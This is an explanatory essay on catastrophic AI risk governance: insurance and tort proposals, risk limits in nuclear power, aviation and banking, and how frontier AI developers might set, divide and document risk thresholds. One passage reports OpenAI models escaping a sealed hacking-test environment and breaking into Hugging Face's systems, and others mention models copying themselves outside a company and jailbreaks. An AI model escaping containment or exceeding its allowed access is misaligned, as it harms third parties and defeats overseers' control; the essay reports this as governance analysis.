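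CSIS raises a serious objection to the nuclear comparison. The roughly one hundred American reactors are in known places under one regulator, and an accident at one is a single local event. AI models run inside millions of business processes, and one defect could cause losses at thousands of companies that share no regulator. Insurers and courts would argue for years over what counted as an AI catastrophe.

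Trout's scheme, however, insures the developers, who are even fewer than the reactors. CSIS accepts that much of the risk is concentrated at the model, although the losses are spread out. Defining the insured event narrowly, for example as a number of deaths to which a frontier model materially contributed, would also reduce disputes. But having so few developers makes the second layer harder to fund. A hundred reactors sharing $13 billion owe about $130 million each, while five AI developers would owe $2.6 billion each, which the richest could afford. To cover $1 trillion, they would owe $200 billion each, the entire value of the hypothetical company.

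In another 2024 paper, *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, Trout suggests that the state should insure harm on that scale and charge every developer a compulsory fee based on the risk it creates. If a developer's model had a 1% yearly chance of causing the $1 trillion catastrophe, the fee would be about $10 billion a year. A safeguard that halved the risk would save the developer $5 billion in fees, so the $3 billion safeguard from the earlier example would pay for itself. Because the developer pays before anything goes wrong, the incentive works even for a disaster that would bankrupt the company or leave no court to hear the case, including extinction, provided that someone puts a value on the loss.

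Someone also has to estimate the probability. At 0.01% a year, the fee would be $100 million instead of $10 billion. Trout proposes surveying experts, including the developers, with a scoring method that rewards honest answers. That might stop people from shading their estimates, but it cannot give them knowledge they lack. Developers would also lobby hard over a figure worth billions to them. Still, they now pay nothing for this part of the risk, and a fee that was wrong by a factor of three would probably be closer to the right amount than zero.

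A government guarantee can also turn into a subsidy. Trout and colleagues cite evidence that the American terrorism insurance scheme, which charges no premium in advance, has made insured companies less careful. They and CSIS both prefer the nuclear model, in which the industry pays for losses before the government does. CSIS wants Congress to draft a guarantee for AI but hold it back until there are enough loss data to set its terms. Waiting is sensible for medium-sized losses such as a widespread software failure, but for the largest catastrophes, there might be no useful loss data until one has happened.

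### Making small accidents expensive

Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, would use the courts instead. In the 2024 paper *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Weil argues that courts should award damages for the risk of an uninsurable catastrophe before it happens, because nobody could collect them afterward. When a smaller accident shows that a developer was running such a risk, courts would award punitive damages, which a defendant pays on top of compensation for the actual harm.

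Suppose a model has a 0.1% chance each year of causing a $1 trillion catastrophe, an expected loss of $1 billion a year. Suppose the same weakness also creates a 10% chance each year of a minor accident. If a court adds $10 billion in punitive damages for each minor accident, the developer's expected punitive damages are $1 billion a year, equal to the expected loss from the catastrophe. A developer worth $200 billion could pay the $10 billion. Under ordinary liability for the catastrophe alone, its expected loss would be at most $200 million a year, because it can't pay more than it is worth.

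The method's weakness is that a catastrophe may come without a minor accident first. If minor accidents had only a 0.2% yearly chance, the damages for each would have to be $500 billion, more than the company could pay. With these figures, the method works fully only if a minor accident is at least five times as likely as the catastrophe. The court would also need an estimate of the catastrophe's probability, and opposing experts would give very different estimates.

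Recent events make the first problem look less severe for some risks. In July 2026, OpenAI models that were taking a hacking test escaped their sealed environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. CSIS reports that the models touched no customer data, so compensation for the actual damage might be small. Hugging Face asked for a full log of the models' actions and $100 million worth of computing for community defences. Under Weil's rule, a court would also consider how likely the same failure was to cause far worse harm, and make OpenAI pay damages for that risk. A pandemic is a harder case, because an attempt to make a pathogen may fail early and leave no victim who could sue.

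Weil's proposal also conflicts with Trout's. Weil wants to expand punitive damages, but Trout and colleagues note that limiting or banning them would make AI liability easier to insure. An insurer that might owe $10 billion for a minor accident would charge far more for cover or refuse to sell it. A high premium is acceptable for Weil's purpose, since it reflects a danger that the developer could reduce. A refusal is more of a problem, especially if the law also made insurance compulsory. A developer that no insurer would cover could then not legally release its model, and insurers would in effect be deciding how much catastrophic risk was too much.

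## How do nuclear power, aviation and banking set limits on rare disasters?

In older dangerous industries, public bodies rather than insurers decide how much risk is too much, and they often put numbers on it:

| Field | Event | Highest acceptable frequency |
|---|---|---|
| US nuclear power | Severe damage to a reactor's core | 1 in 10,000 per reactor per year |
| US aviation | Any one type of catastrophic system failure | 1 in a billion per flight hour |
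| British industry | Death of a given member of the public | 1 in 10,000 per year |
| British industry | One accident that kills 50 people or more | 1 in 5,000 per site per year |
| International banking | Loan losses larger than a bank's capital | 1 in 1,000 per bank per year |

Some of these figures are much less binding than they look.

### The American nuclear goals

After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, advisers and investigators pressed the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to state how safe a reactor had to be. The NRC adopted two numerical objectives in 1986, and its *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy* traces their origins. For people within a mile of a plant, the risk of a quick death from a reactor accident should be at most 0.1% of their risk of dying in all other accidents. For people within 10 miles, the risk of fatal cancer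 from the plant should be at most 0.1% of their risk of fatal cancer from all other causes. The objectives come to about 5 in 10 million a year for quick deaths and 2 in a million a year for cancer. The NRC considered 0.1% low enough that neighbours would have no special reason to worry.

Nobody can observe risks that small at a single plant, so engineers work with an earlier event in the chain. In 1990 the NRC endorsed a benchmark for core damage of less than 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year (one reactor running for one year). For newer designs, it also accepted that the containment building should fail in no more than 1 in 10 of those accidents. Multiplying the two gives 1 in 100,000 per reactor-year for a large release of radiation. A fleet of 100 reactors that just met both figures would average about one core-damage accident a century and one large release every 1,000 years.

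The goals are still NRC policy, according to the agency's *Commission Policy Statements*, but they are not licence conditions. The NRC uses them to judge whether its rules are strict enough. In 1990 it said that benchmarks such as the core-damage figure were "not to be imposed as requirements".

A rule the NRC proposed in July 2026 would give numerical risk limits a more direct role. According to ACRS's *Proposed Rulemaking on Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices* (2026), a letter from the NRC's advisory committee on reactor safety, operators would use the limits to assess changes to a plant. A change would have to add less than 5 in 10 million to the annual chance of core damage, and the plant's total annual chance would have to stay below 1 in 10,000. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2026) lists 29 December 2026 as the planned date for the final rule.

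The goals also exclude sabotage, because the NRC had no basis for measuring the risk when it drafted them. The NRC has never set a goal for land contamination, although its staff pointed to Chernobyl as evidence that contamination can be a major harm to society. And because the health objectives measure the risk to an individual, they don't account for how many people live near a plant.

### One in a billion per flight hour

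In American aviation, the probability of a failure that would prevent "continued safe flight and landing" should not exceed 1 in a billion per flight hour, as Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, report. The figure comes from accident records. *AMJ 25.1309*, an older European guidance document, started from about one serious accident per million flight hours and attributed about 10% of those accidents to the aircraft's systems. That gives one system-related accident per 10 million hours. The International Federation of Airworthiness explains the next step, which is to assume that a large aircraft has 100 failure conditions that could each cause a fatal accident. Sharing the allowance equally among them gives

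10⁻⁷ ÷ 100 = 10⁻⁹ per hour

The 100 is a round assumption, and the division protects passengers only if engineers have found all the dangerous failures.

The number appears in *System Design and Analysis* (2024), non-binding guidance from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) that presents its methods as one acceptable way to comply with a binding rule. The rule requires catastrophic failures to be "extremely improbable". It also requires that no single failure cause a catastrophe, however unlikely that failure is.

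For some evacuation equipment, the FAA requires particular design features or demonstrations of reliability instead of a probability, because too many factors affect how an evacuation unfolds.

### Curves for accidents with many deaths

A limit on each person's risk is the same whether 1,000 people die separately or in one accident. Regulators can distinguish these cases with a frequency-number (F-N) curve, which plots the yearly frequency, F, of accidents that kill N or more people against N, using logarithmic axes. An engineer plots the plant's curve and checks whether it rises above a limit line at any point.

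Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which regulates workplace safety, supplies one point for such a line. HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People*, published in 2001, proposes treating an accident that kills 50 people or more as intolerable if its estimated frequency is above 1 in 5,000 a year. Analysts often extend that point into a straight line with the formula

F = C ÷ Nᵃ

where C fixes the height of the line and a fixes its steepness. On logarithmic axes, the line's slope is −a. With a slope of −1, an accident ten times as deadly has to be ten times as rare. With a slope of −2, which Dutch authorities have used, it has to be a hundred times as rare.

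A hypothetical plant has three possible accidents. Each year, there is a 1 in 2,000 chance of one that kills 10 people, a 1 in 4,000 chance of one that kills 100, and a 1 in a million chance of one that kills 1,000. Both limit lines below pass through HSE's point.

| Deaths | Plant's yearly frequency of at least this many | Limit, slope −1 | Limit, slope −2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 in 1,330 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 200 |
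| 100 | 1 in 4,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 20,000 |
| 1,000 | 1 in a million | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 2 million |

The plant exceeds both limits at 100 deaths. At 1,000 deaths, it easily meets the limit with a slope of −1 but exceeds the one with a slope of −2. The steeper limit reflects extra aversion to large accidents, beyond their expected number of deaths.

In 1980 the NRC's advisers proposed a milder version of this aversion. They would have raised the number of early deaths in an accident to the power of 1.2, so 1,000 deaths would count as about 4,000. The 1986 goals contain no such weighting.

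People disagree about whether large accidents deserve extra weight. A disaster can overwhelm hospitals and destroy a whole community, which 1,000 scattered accidents do not. But a regulator that weights large accidents heavily may spend money preventing them that would have saved more lives elsewhere. The case for a steep line is probably strongest where the largest accidents would make recovery impossible, but engineers drew these lines for plants whose worst accidents leave most of the country intact.

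### The duty below the limit

HSE divides risk to individuals into three bands. For a member of the public, a yearly chance of death above 1 in 10,000 is normally unacceptable, and a chance below 1 in a million is broadly acceptable. Between those limits, the risk is tolerable only if the operator has made it "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). This means the operator must adopt a safety measure unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the benefit.

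Suppose a chemical site has 1,000 neighbours, each with a 1 in 50,000 yearly chance of dying in an accident there. Over 30 years, that comes to 0.6 expected deaths. A safeguard that halves the risk would prevent 0.3 deaths, worth £600,000 if each death avoided is worth £2 million. An ordinary cost-benefit analysis would reject the safeguard if it cost £1 million. Under ALARP, the operator would probably have to buy it, because the cost is not grossly higher than the benefit. HSE's *COMAH Safety Reports* quotes guidance that this judgement should also reflect "large numbers of people being killed in one go".

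American regulators are moving away from a similar duty for radiation. In July, the NRC (2026) proposed to drop the principle that doses should be "as low as reasonably achievable" and require only compliance with fixed dose limits. It argued that the extra duty can add cost and complexity without a measurable gain in safety. Edwin Lyman, director of nuclear power safety at the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, replies in *NRC Proposes to Weaken Radiation Protections, Putting Workers and Communities at Risk* (2026) that the change would expose workers and the public to more radiation to save the industry money.

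The NRC's argument works better for radiation doses than it would for rare disasters. A supervisor can check a worker's dose against the limit because a badge records it, but the yearly chance of a catastrophe can only be estimated. If a company stops reducing the risk once its estimate reaches the limit, the actual risk may still be well above it. A duty to keep reducing the risk gives some protection against that mistake.

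### What banks measured

Banks hold capital, mostly shareholders' money, to absorb losses. For decades, many measured their trading risk with value at risk, the loss they expect to exceed on only a small share of days, such as 1 in 100. The measure does not show how large the losses could be on those days.

Two portfolios might each have a 1% chance of losing more than $10 million in a day, and so the same value at risk of $10 million. When the first loses more than that, it always loses $12 million. The second has a 0.9% chance of losing $12 million and a 0.1% chance of losing $5 billion, which could bankrupt the bank. A trader could also earn a steady income by selling insurance against a rare crash, and value at risk might not change.

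Expected shortfall is the average loss on the days beyond the cut-off. It is $12 million for the first portfolio and about $511 million for the second:

(0.9 × $12 million + 0.1 × $5 billion) ÷ 1 ≈ $511 million

The Basel Committee, a group of central banks and bank supervisors that writes international rules, replaced value at risk with expected shortfall in its revised trading rules. The rules use the average of the worst 2.5% of outcomes. Expected shortfall includes the size of the extreme losses that value at risk ignores, but it depends on the estimated probability of the rarest ones. If the bank put the chance of the $5 billion loss at 0.01% instead of 0.1%, expected shortfall would drop from $511 million to about $62 million.

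A reverse stress test avoids that estimate. Managers assume the bank has failed and work backwards to find events that could have caused it, such as a fall in house prices just as lenders withdraw their money. They then consider whether those events are more plausible than they had assumed and how to keep them from ruining the bank. British regulators have required these tests since 2010. The resulting list can expose weaknesses to events that a bank's model treats as nearly impossible, but it doesn't set a limit on how likely failure may be.

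### Did the limits hold?

The nuclear accident record is roughly consistent with the American benchmark but cannot confirm it. The best-known accidents, at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima, melted the cores of five large power reactors, three of them at Fukushima. The world's power reactors have run for roughly 20,000 reactor-years, so the observed rate is about 1 in 4,000 per reactor-year, two and a half times the benchmark. Counts that include partial melting at smaller or earlier reactors are higher.

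The same tsunami caused all three Fukushima meltdowns. Counting them as one accident lowers the rate to about 1 in 6,700 per reactor-year. Even if the true rate were exactly 1 in 10,000, the chance of three or more accidents in 20,000 reactor-years would be about one in three. The benchmark was also never binding on the Soviet Union or Japan.

American reactors have had no core damage since the NRC adopted its goals. About 100 reactors over 40 years make 4,000 reactor-years, for which the 3/n rule gives an upper bound of about 1 in 1,300 per reactor per year. The record is therefore consistent with the benchmark, but also with a risk seven times higher.

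For a single plant, regulators have to rely on calculation. The Union of Concerned Scientists (2019) compared Sequoyah and Watts Bar, two Tennessee plants with the same design and owner. The original calculations estimated that an accident was 13 times as likely at Watts Bar as at Sequoyah, while later ones estimated that it was only twice as likely. Errors of that size matter a great deal when the limit is a single number.

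Aviation's worst recent failure came from a wrong classification. Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed within five months, in 2018 and 2019, after software acting on one faulty sensor repeatedly pushed the nose down. Boeing had rated this failure as less than catastrophic because it assumed that pilots would react quickly, so the 1-in-a-billion standard never applied to it. Fewer than 400 of the aircraft had been in service, for less than two years, so even flying day and night they could have logged only about 7 million hours. Two crashes in that time is at least 280 times the rate the standard allows for a catastrophic failure. At Congress's instruction, the FAA now puts more emphasis on documenting how quickly pilots are expected to respond.

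Estimates for new technology have also been far off. Boeing predicted that batteries on its 787 would emit smoke less than once in 10 million flight hours, but two failed in January 2013, before the fleet had flown 100,000 hours. According to the FAA rule *System Safety Assessments* (2024), accident investigators later recommended that the agency make sure manufacturers justify the assumptions and data behind such estimates. The rule also tightened standards for hidden failures, after the FAA found that weak standards had contributed to past accidents and incidents.

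Flying is still extremely safe, partly because regulators can act on such evidence quickly. They grounded both aircraft.

Banking did much worse than nuclear power and aviation. In August 2007 David Viniar, Goldman Sachs's chief financial officer, said the bank was seeing 25-standard-deviation moves several days in a row. If daily returns followed a bell curve, one such day would be unlikely in the lifetime of the universe. The models were wrong, in many cases because banks had based them on a few calm years of prices with no nationwide fall in American house prices. The Basel Committee later found that trading losses in the crisis far exceeded the capital its rules required.

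Banks were supposed to hold enough capital to cover their loan losses in all but one year in 1,000. If 100 large banks each had a 1 in 1,000 yearly chance of failing and their failures were independent, four or more would fail in the same year about once in 260,000 years. In the autumn of 2008, European governments rescued Fortis, Dexia, Royal Bank of Scotland and HBOS within about two weeks. Europe had only just adopted the 1-in-1,000 standard, so these banks had taken on much of their risk under older rules. Still, the crisis showed that a limit on each bank's risk is a poor guide to the risk of the whole banking system when all the banks depend on the same markets.

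### What AI developers lack

Nuclear power, aviation and banking all have public limits, a unit for measuring exposure, data on the parts of the system and a licence that a regulator can withhold. Frontier AI has little of this:

| | Nuclear power | Aviation | Banking | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets or approves the limit | NRC | FAA | Basel Committee and national supervisors | No public body |
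| Unit of exposure | Reactor-year | Flight hour | Trading day or year | None agreed |
| Data on parts | Failures of pumps and valves | Failures of aircraft parts | Prices and loan defaults | Model tests and some records of misuse |
| Licence | To operate a reactor | To sell an aircraft design | To run a bank | None in the United States |

Legislators could set a public limit on risk and establish a licence. IChemE's *Model Code for the Management of Risk Issues* notes that in Britain, Parliament defines the public's attitude to major industrial hazards, and the Health and Safety Executive makes companies comply. A company that sets its own limit has no comparable authority to accept a risk on behalf of its neighbours. In 2024, Koessler and colleagues found that AI companies did not appear to have clear limits on the likelihood and severity of harm they would accept.

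Choosing the unit for a risk limit is difficult. A limit per model would allow a company's total risk to grow with every release, and a limit per user would allow it to grow with the number of customers. A yearly limit for the whole company avoids both problems, but ten companies that each met it could together create ten times the risk.

Data on how often components fail will take AI developers the longest to gather. A reactor's designers know what each pump does and can count how often similar pumps fail. Touzet and colleagues point out that AI developers have no such blueprint, because a model's internal structure comes from training rather than piece-by-piece design. They surveyed five industries, including nuclear power, aviation and finance, and found that all of them combine probabilities with firm requirements, such as the FAA's rule that no single failure may be catastrophic. AI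 developers can test how often a filter fails, but they cannot yet guarantee that a model will never behave in a particular way.

Deliberate misuse is a further difficulty. Terrorists look for the weakest point in a safety system, so past equipment failure rates are a poor guide to what they will manage next. The NRC's numerical goals exclude sabotage, but an AI-enabled pandemic would most likely begin with a deliberate act.

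## What would a usable limit on catastrophic AI risk look like?

No public body has set a numerical limit on catastrophic AI risk, but researchers have worked out several ways to express one. For a limit to be usable, a company must be able to tell whether a model would exceed it before training or releasing the model, and outsiders must be able to check the company's conclusion. This is difficult because people want to limit the probability of harm, while companies can most easily measure what a model can do.

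### Should the limit decide or advise?

Koessler and colleagues describe two ways to use a risk threshold. A company can apply it directly by estimating the risk of a planned release and adding safeguards until the risk is below the threshold. Most industries that have such thresholds use them this way. A company can also apply the threshold indirectly by working out in advance how capable a model would have to be for the risk to cross it, and which safeguards would bring the risk back down. At release, staff then only have to test whether the model has reached that level of capability.

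Their main argument for risk thresholds is that these thresholds apply directly to harm to society, whereas a capability threshold may target an ability that turns out to be harmless. Measuring risks in a common unit also exposes inconsistencies. A company that sets its capability thresholds by intuition might, without noticing, tolerate a yearly risk of 1 in 1,000 from hacking but only 1 in 100,000 from biology. A company that sets a numerical limit in advance will also find it harder to accept whatever risk estimate it later gets.

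The main argument against numerical risk limits is that the estimates are unreliable. AI is also a general-purpose technology, and no developer can foresee or be responsible for every use of it. Koessler and colleagues would therefore narrow the limits' scope, for example to single events that cause large-scale harm. People will also disagree about the value judgements behind any number, but companies already make those judgements with every release, without stating them.

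Incentives are harder to deal with. A company that cannot change a limit of 1 in 10,000 still has an incentive to get a lower risk estimate, and it can look for an expert who will put the risk at 1 in 20,000. Koessler and colleagues suggest asking separate assessors about separate stages of an attack, so that no single assessor produces the total, and having regulators check the result.

They conclude that risk thresholds should inform decisions but not determine them until estimates improve. For now, companies should use risk thresholds mainly to set capability thresholds, and base decisions mostly on those. Crossing a risk threshold might oblige managers to notify the board or a regulator, who could have a veto. This approach is realistic about the quality of the estimates, but a company can easily override an advisory limit to meet a launch date. An automatic consequence, even just a compulsory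 board vote, would at least leave a record that the company went ahead anyway.

### Turning a limit into test scores

The indirect route must translate a probability into something staff can measure. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) proposes doing this with pairs of indicators. If a key risk indicator, such as a score on a hacking test, reaches a set level, then a key control indicator, such as the share of attacks that the safeguards stop, must reach a matching level. The risk tolerance and the two indicator levels depend on each other, so fixing any two determines the third. If the company cannot reach the required level of control, it must halt development.

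Campos and colleagues give a fictional example that uses Cybench, a set of hacking tasks. If a model solves 60% of the tasks, the company must protect it to a specified security level to keep the yearly chance of $500 million in economic damage below 1%. For harms that are hard to measure, they would describe the harm in words and put a number only on its probability, as in "no more than 10% chance per year" that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure.

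Somebody has to build and defend the risk model that links the 60% to the 1%. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which drew on a workshop of 22 experts, lists validating such models as an open question. This is a good reason to write down the tolerance separately from the indicators, as *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) also recommends. Tests go out of date quickly, and if a test score is the only limit, there is no usable limit once the test is outdated.

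A recent proposal uses a different indicator and leaves out the probability. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested that developers adopt common limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. A developer would not cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a set milestone. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), welcomes shared measures but sees drawbacks in basing a limit on loss. Developers measure loss before the stage of training that teaches models to write code and solve science problems, so two models with the same loss could differ greatly in how dangerous they are. The advantage of loss is that a company can measure it directly, unlike the probability of a pandemic.

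### Tiers and safety buffers

With a single limit, a small difference in risk can decide whether a model is allowed or forbidden. *Risk Tiers* (Caputo, Campos and colleagues, 2025) reports on a meeting in Oxford where experts explored a graded scheme, with tiers such as "acceptable", "risky", "dangerous" and "unacceptable". Each tier would have its own safeguards, fixed in advance. A developer would assign a model to a tier before training, during training and before release, and again after release if new attack methods or tools made the model more dangerous.

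Because estimates are uncertain, each boundary would have a safety buffer. If estimates in some domain are often wrong by a factor of ten, a model with an estimated risk of 1 in 50,000 would go into the tier for 1 in 5,000. The buffers would be larger in the higher tiers, where mistakes do more harm. According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026), developers often leave such buffers out.

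Caputo and colleagues compare two ways of attaching safeguards to a tier. Under a risk budget, the company may choose any safeguards that bring the estimated risk down far enough, so it has a reason to find cheap and effective ones. Alternatively, a regulator could require particular safeguards, such as protection against theft of the model, whatever they cost. Risk budgets only work if someone can measure how much each safeguard reduces the risk. Where nobody can measure this, as with most safeguards against loss of control, requiring particular safeguards seems better.

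For harms that can't be quantified, they would define the tiers by scenario, with the full harm as the top tier and partial versions as the lower ones. For loss of control, a lower tier might begin when a model copies itself to a computer outside the company. The company can recognize that event when it happens, but it still has to estimate how likely the event is to lead to something worse.

### One limit, divided twenty ways

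Suppose society accepts a yearly chance of 1 in 10,000 that frontier AI causes a catastrophe. Caputo and colleagues point out that society bears the risk from all companies together, so the companies have to share this total. Suppose there are five developers, and each faces four kinds of risk: biological weapons, chemical weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. Equal shares give each developer, for each kind of risk,

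(1 ÷ 10,000) ÷ (5 × 4) = 5 in a million a year

Dividing a limit like this is safe even if the risks share causes, because the chance that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their separate chances. The shares do not have to be equal. A developer that specializes in coding might want a limit of 14 in a million for cyberattacks and accept 2 in a million for each of the other risks. American space regulators did the reverse of dividing a limit. They replaced separate limits of 30 in a million for each of three dangers from a rocket launch with one limit of 100 in a million for all three combined, which raised the total only slightly.

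Suppose that 1,000 people a year try to use one developer's model for a biological attack, and that each would have a 1 in 10,000 chance of succeeding if the model had no safeguards. That makes 0.1 expected catastrophes a year, 20,000 times the developer's share for biological weapons. To stay within that share, the safeguards can let through only 1 attempt in 20,000, which means stopping 99.995% of them.

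To show this at 95% confidence, the developer needs about 60,000 independent trials without a failure, by the same 3/n rule that applies to years without a disaster. With one failure, the developer needs about 95,000 trials. Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, count something as a misuse attempt only if a novice spends more than two weeks on it. At two weeks each, 60,000 attempts would take about 2,300 person-years of work. Automated attacks are much faster, but 60,000 rewordings of the same trick are not independent, so as evidence they are closer to one trial than to 60,000.

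The requirement also becomes stricter as models improve, which is the relationship between the indicators that Campos and colleagues describe:

| Chance that an attempt succeeds without safeguards | Share the safeguards must stop | Trials needed without a failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.95% | 6,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 99.995% | 60,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 99.9995% | 600,000 |

Two layers of safeguards would make testing far easier if they failed independently. Each layer would have to stop only about 99.3% of attempts, and about 420 trials per layer without a failure would be enough to show that. But if even 1 attempt in 1,000 gets past both layers for the same reason, the developer exceeds its share by a factor of 20.

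A safeguard that works almost all the time may still be too weak. If attempts arrive evenly through the year, a safeguard that lets through 0.005% of them is equivalent to a perfect one that is switched off for 26 minutes a year. A jailbreak (a way of getting a model to ignore its safeguards) that circulates online for a weekend would exceed those 26 minutes many times over, although few attackers could finish their work in a weekend.

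So a developer can state this limit but probably can't prove that it complies. The calculation is still useful to a board. After 3,000 trials without a failure, the developer could say only that its biological risk was below 1 in 10,000 a year, which is the whole of society's allowance. The board could also see that halving the number of attempts through identity checks would lower the requirement to 99.99%.

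The starting figure of 1 in 10,000 is only an example, and figures for acceptable risk vary widely. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey of other industries in which the acceptable yearly frequency of an accident with 1,000 deaths ranged from 1 in a million to 1 in 100 billion. According to PC Gamer, the computer scientist Stuart Russell testified that people would accept a risk of human extinction closer to 1 in 100 million a year. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) cites expert estimates of a 2% chance of an AI-related catastrophe by 2050. That averages about 8 in 10,000 a year, eight times the limit in the example.

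### Sixty releases a year

Companies decide one release at a time, so a limit per release looks natural. Suppose every developer promises not to release a model with more than a 0.1% chance of causing a catastrophe, and the industry makes 60 releases a year. If each release just meets the limit and the risks are independent, the yearly chance of at least one catastrophe is

1 − 0.999⁶⁰ ≈ 5.8%

Over ten years at that pace, the chance of a catastrophe is about 45%, even if every company stays within its limit on every release. To stay within society's limit of 1 in 10,000 a year, each release could carry a risk of only about 1 in 600,000, and less if the companies released more models. The total would be lower if new models replaced old ones and attracted the same attackers, but a per-release limit gives nobody a reason to check whether that happens.

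Limits on marginal risk, the risk a model adds to what already exists, can hide the same build-up. If each of the 60 releases raises the risk by 2% compared with the models already available, the risk more than triples in a year. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns that using existing models as the baseline could make risk grow exponentially. Ziosi and colleagues add that developers use different baselines, including their own earlier models and competitors' models, so nobody may notice how far the total has risen.

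Koessler and colleagues nevertheless think marginal risk is usually the right measure where AI worsens an existing danger such as cyberattacks, since a developer should not be held responsible for hacking that would have happened anyway. They want the increase measured in absolute terms, because a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks. They also see a danger in including competitors' expected models in the baseline, since each company could then behave recklessly because it expects the others to. A fixed baseline, such as the world before a stated date, would avoid most of this problem, though it gets harder to estimate every year.

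### A number, a ban or an argument

A board could set its limit without stating a probability, by prohibiting an outcome or by requiring managers to make a convincing case that a model is safe.

| Form | Example | What it can express | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability limit | "Below 5 in a million a year" | How much risk is too much, and how far over the limit the company is | How good the evidence is |
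| Prohibited outcome | "Zero tolerance for mass death" | That no reward justifies the outcome | How much remaining risk is acceptable |
| Required argument | "No release without a reviewed safety case" | Which evidence and assumptions the decision depends on | How much risk is acceptable, unless the case includes a number |

A company that builds frontier models cannot meet a "zero tolerance" limit, because it cannot reduce the chance of catastrophe to zero. If it keeps building them, it accepts some risk without saying how much. A zero-tolerance limit also doesn't help managers with ordinary choices, since a safeguard that cuts the yearly risk from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100,000 still leaves the company in breach. If every near miss counts as a breach, staff also have a reason not to report them.

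Bans work much better for things the company itself does. Kaplan writes that "we must avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight", meaning AI that builds better AI with no person in control. A board could turn that into a rule that no model may start training its successor until a named person approves. Managers can obey such a rule completely, and an auditor can check the records to see whether they did. A company can use such a ban alongside a numerical limit, as aviation does with its single-failure rule.

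A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. In an example by Clymer and colleagues, a developer argues that an AI assistant keeps expected harm from novices' misuse below a threshold, T. Testers try to get dangerous help from the assistant, and the developer records how long they take, then estimates how many would-be attackers would keep trying that long. Recording times gives more information per trial than counting passes and failures, so the developer may need fewer than 60,000 trials. But the estimate relies on expert guesses about how patient attackers are.

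The written case shows that its conclusion holds only if the testers are more competent than the average novice attacker, their requests resemble real ones, and the model behaves in tests as it does in use. The developer also has to show that the risk would stay acceptable if the safeguards suddenly stopped working and repairs took a month. The biological example would fail this requirement, because one month without safeguards would use up the developer's yearly share more than 1,600 times over. A board that saw only "99.995%" would not learn how much the risk depends on quick repairs.

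But a safety case needs T, and someone has to choose it. So a sensible policy would probably combine all three forms, with a numerical limit on total risk, bans on certain conduct by the company, and a safety case to show that the company has met both.

### May benefits buy extra risk?

Society accepts thousands of road deaths because people want to drive, so it would be odd to ignore benefits when setting a limit for AI risk. Koessler and colleagues think benefits should always count at that stage. They read the common advice to disregard benefits above an unacceptable level of risk as referring to how a company applies the limit, not to setting it.

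The timing matters because a limit that benefits can override at release would rise with the company's own sales forecast. Suppose a model has a 1 in 10,000 chance of killing 10 million people, or 1,000 expected deaths. At the rate implied by the Centre for the Governance of AI's bioterrorism estimates, those deaths would cost about $8 billion. If the company forecasts $50 billion in benefits, the release passes, and it would still pass if the risk were five times higher.

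Shipping regulators have tried to weigh benefits against deaths more rigorously by taking the ratio of the two from aviation, using company revenue to estimate benefits, and applying it to ships. Koessler and colleagues doubt that revenue would capture AI's contribution to basic science. Caputo and colleagues eventually want to weigh benefits, but would base risk tiers only on harm until researchers can measure both. Ziosi and colleagues also consider cost-benefit analysis poorly suited to decisions with high uncertainty and unquantifiable harms.

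If a model reduces the same kind of harm that the limit covers, its developer should be able to count that reduction, but only with evidence as strong as it would need for a safeguard. For example, a model that helps software companies repair flaws faster than criminals can exploit them may lower the yearly chance of a catastrophic cyberattack, which is the quantity being limited.

### A clause for the board

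A board that accepted all this might adopt something like the following. The first line uses the example's figure of 1 in 50,000, which is one fifth of society's 1 in 10,000.

1. In any year, the chance that our models cause or materially contribute to a catastrophe must stay below 1 in 50,000.
2. A catastrophe is a single incident with more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage.
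3. Before each major training run and each release, management will estimate this chance, use the upper end of its range and have an outside reviewer check it.
4. If the estimate exceeds the limit, we will pause the training or withhold the model until new safeguards bring the estimate below it.
5. Neither expected benefits nor a competitor's plans justify exceeding the limit.
6. Only the full board may change this clause, and it must publish the change and its reasons 90 days in advance.

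The first line covers the whole company, so releasing more models does not increase the risk it is allowed. But the figure assumes five developers, and nobody has the authority to assign the shares or shrink them when a sixth arrives. "In any year" is also ambiguous. Koessler and colleagues note that making a biological weapon may take several years, so the line should count all future harm from a model in the year of its release. "Materially contribute" needs a test too. The usual legal test is whether the harm would have happened without the model. If an attacker could have used either of two companies' models, each company could say the harm would have happened without its own.

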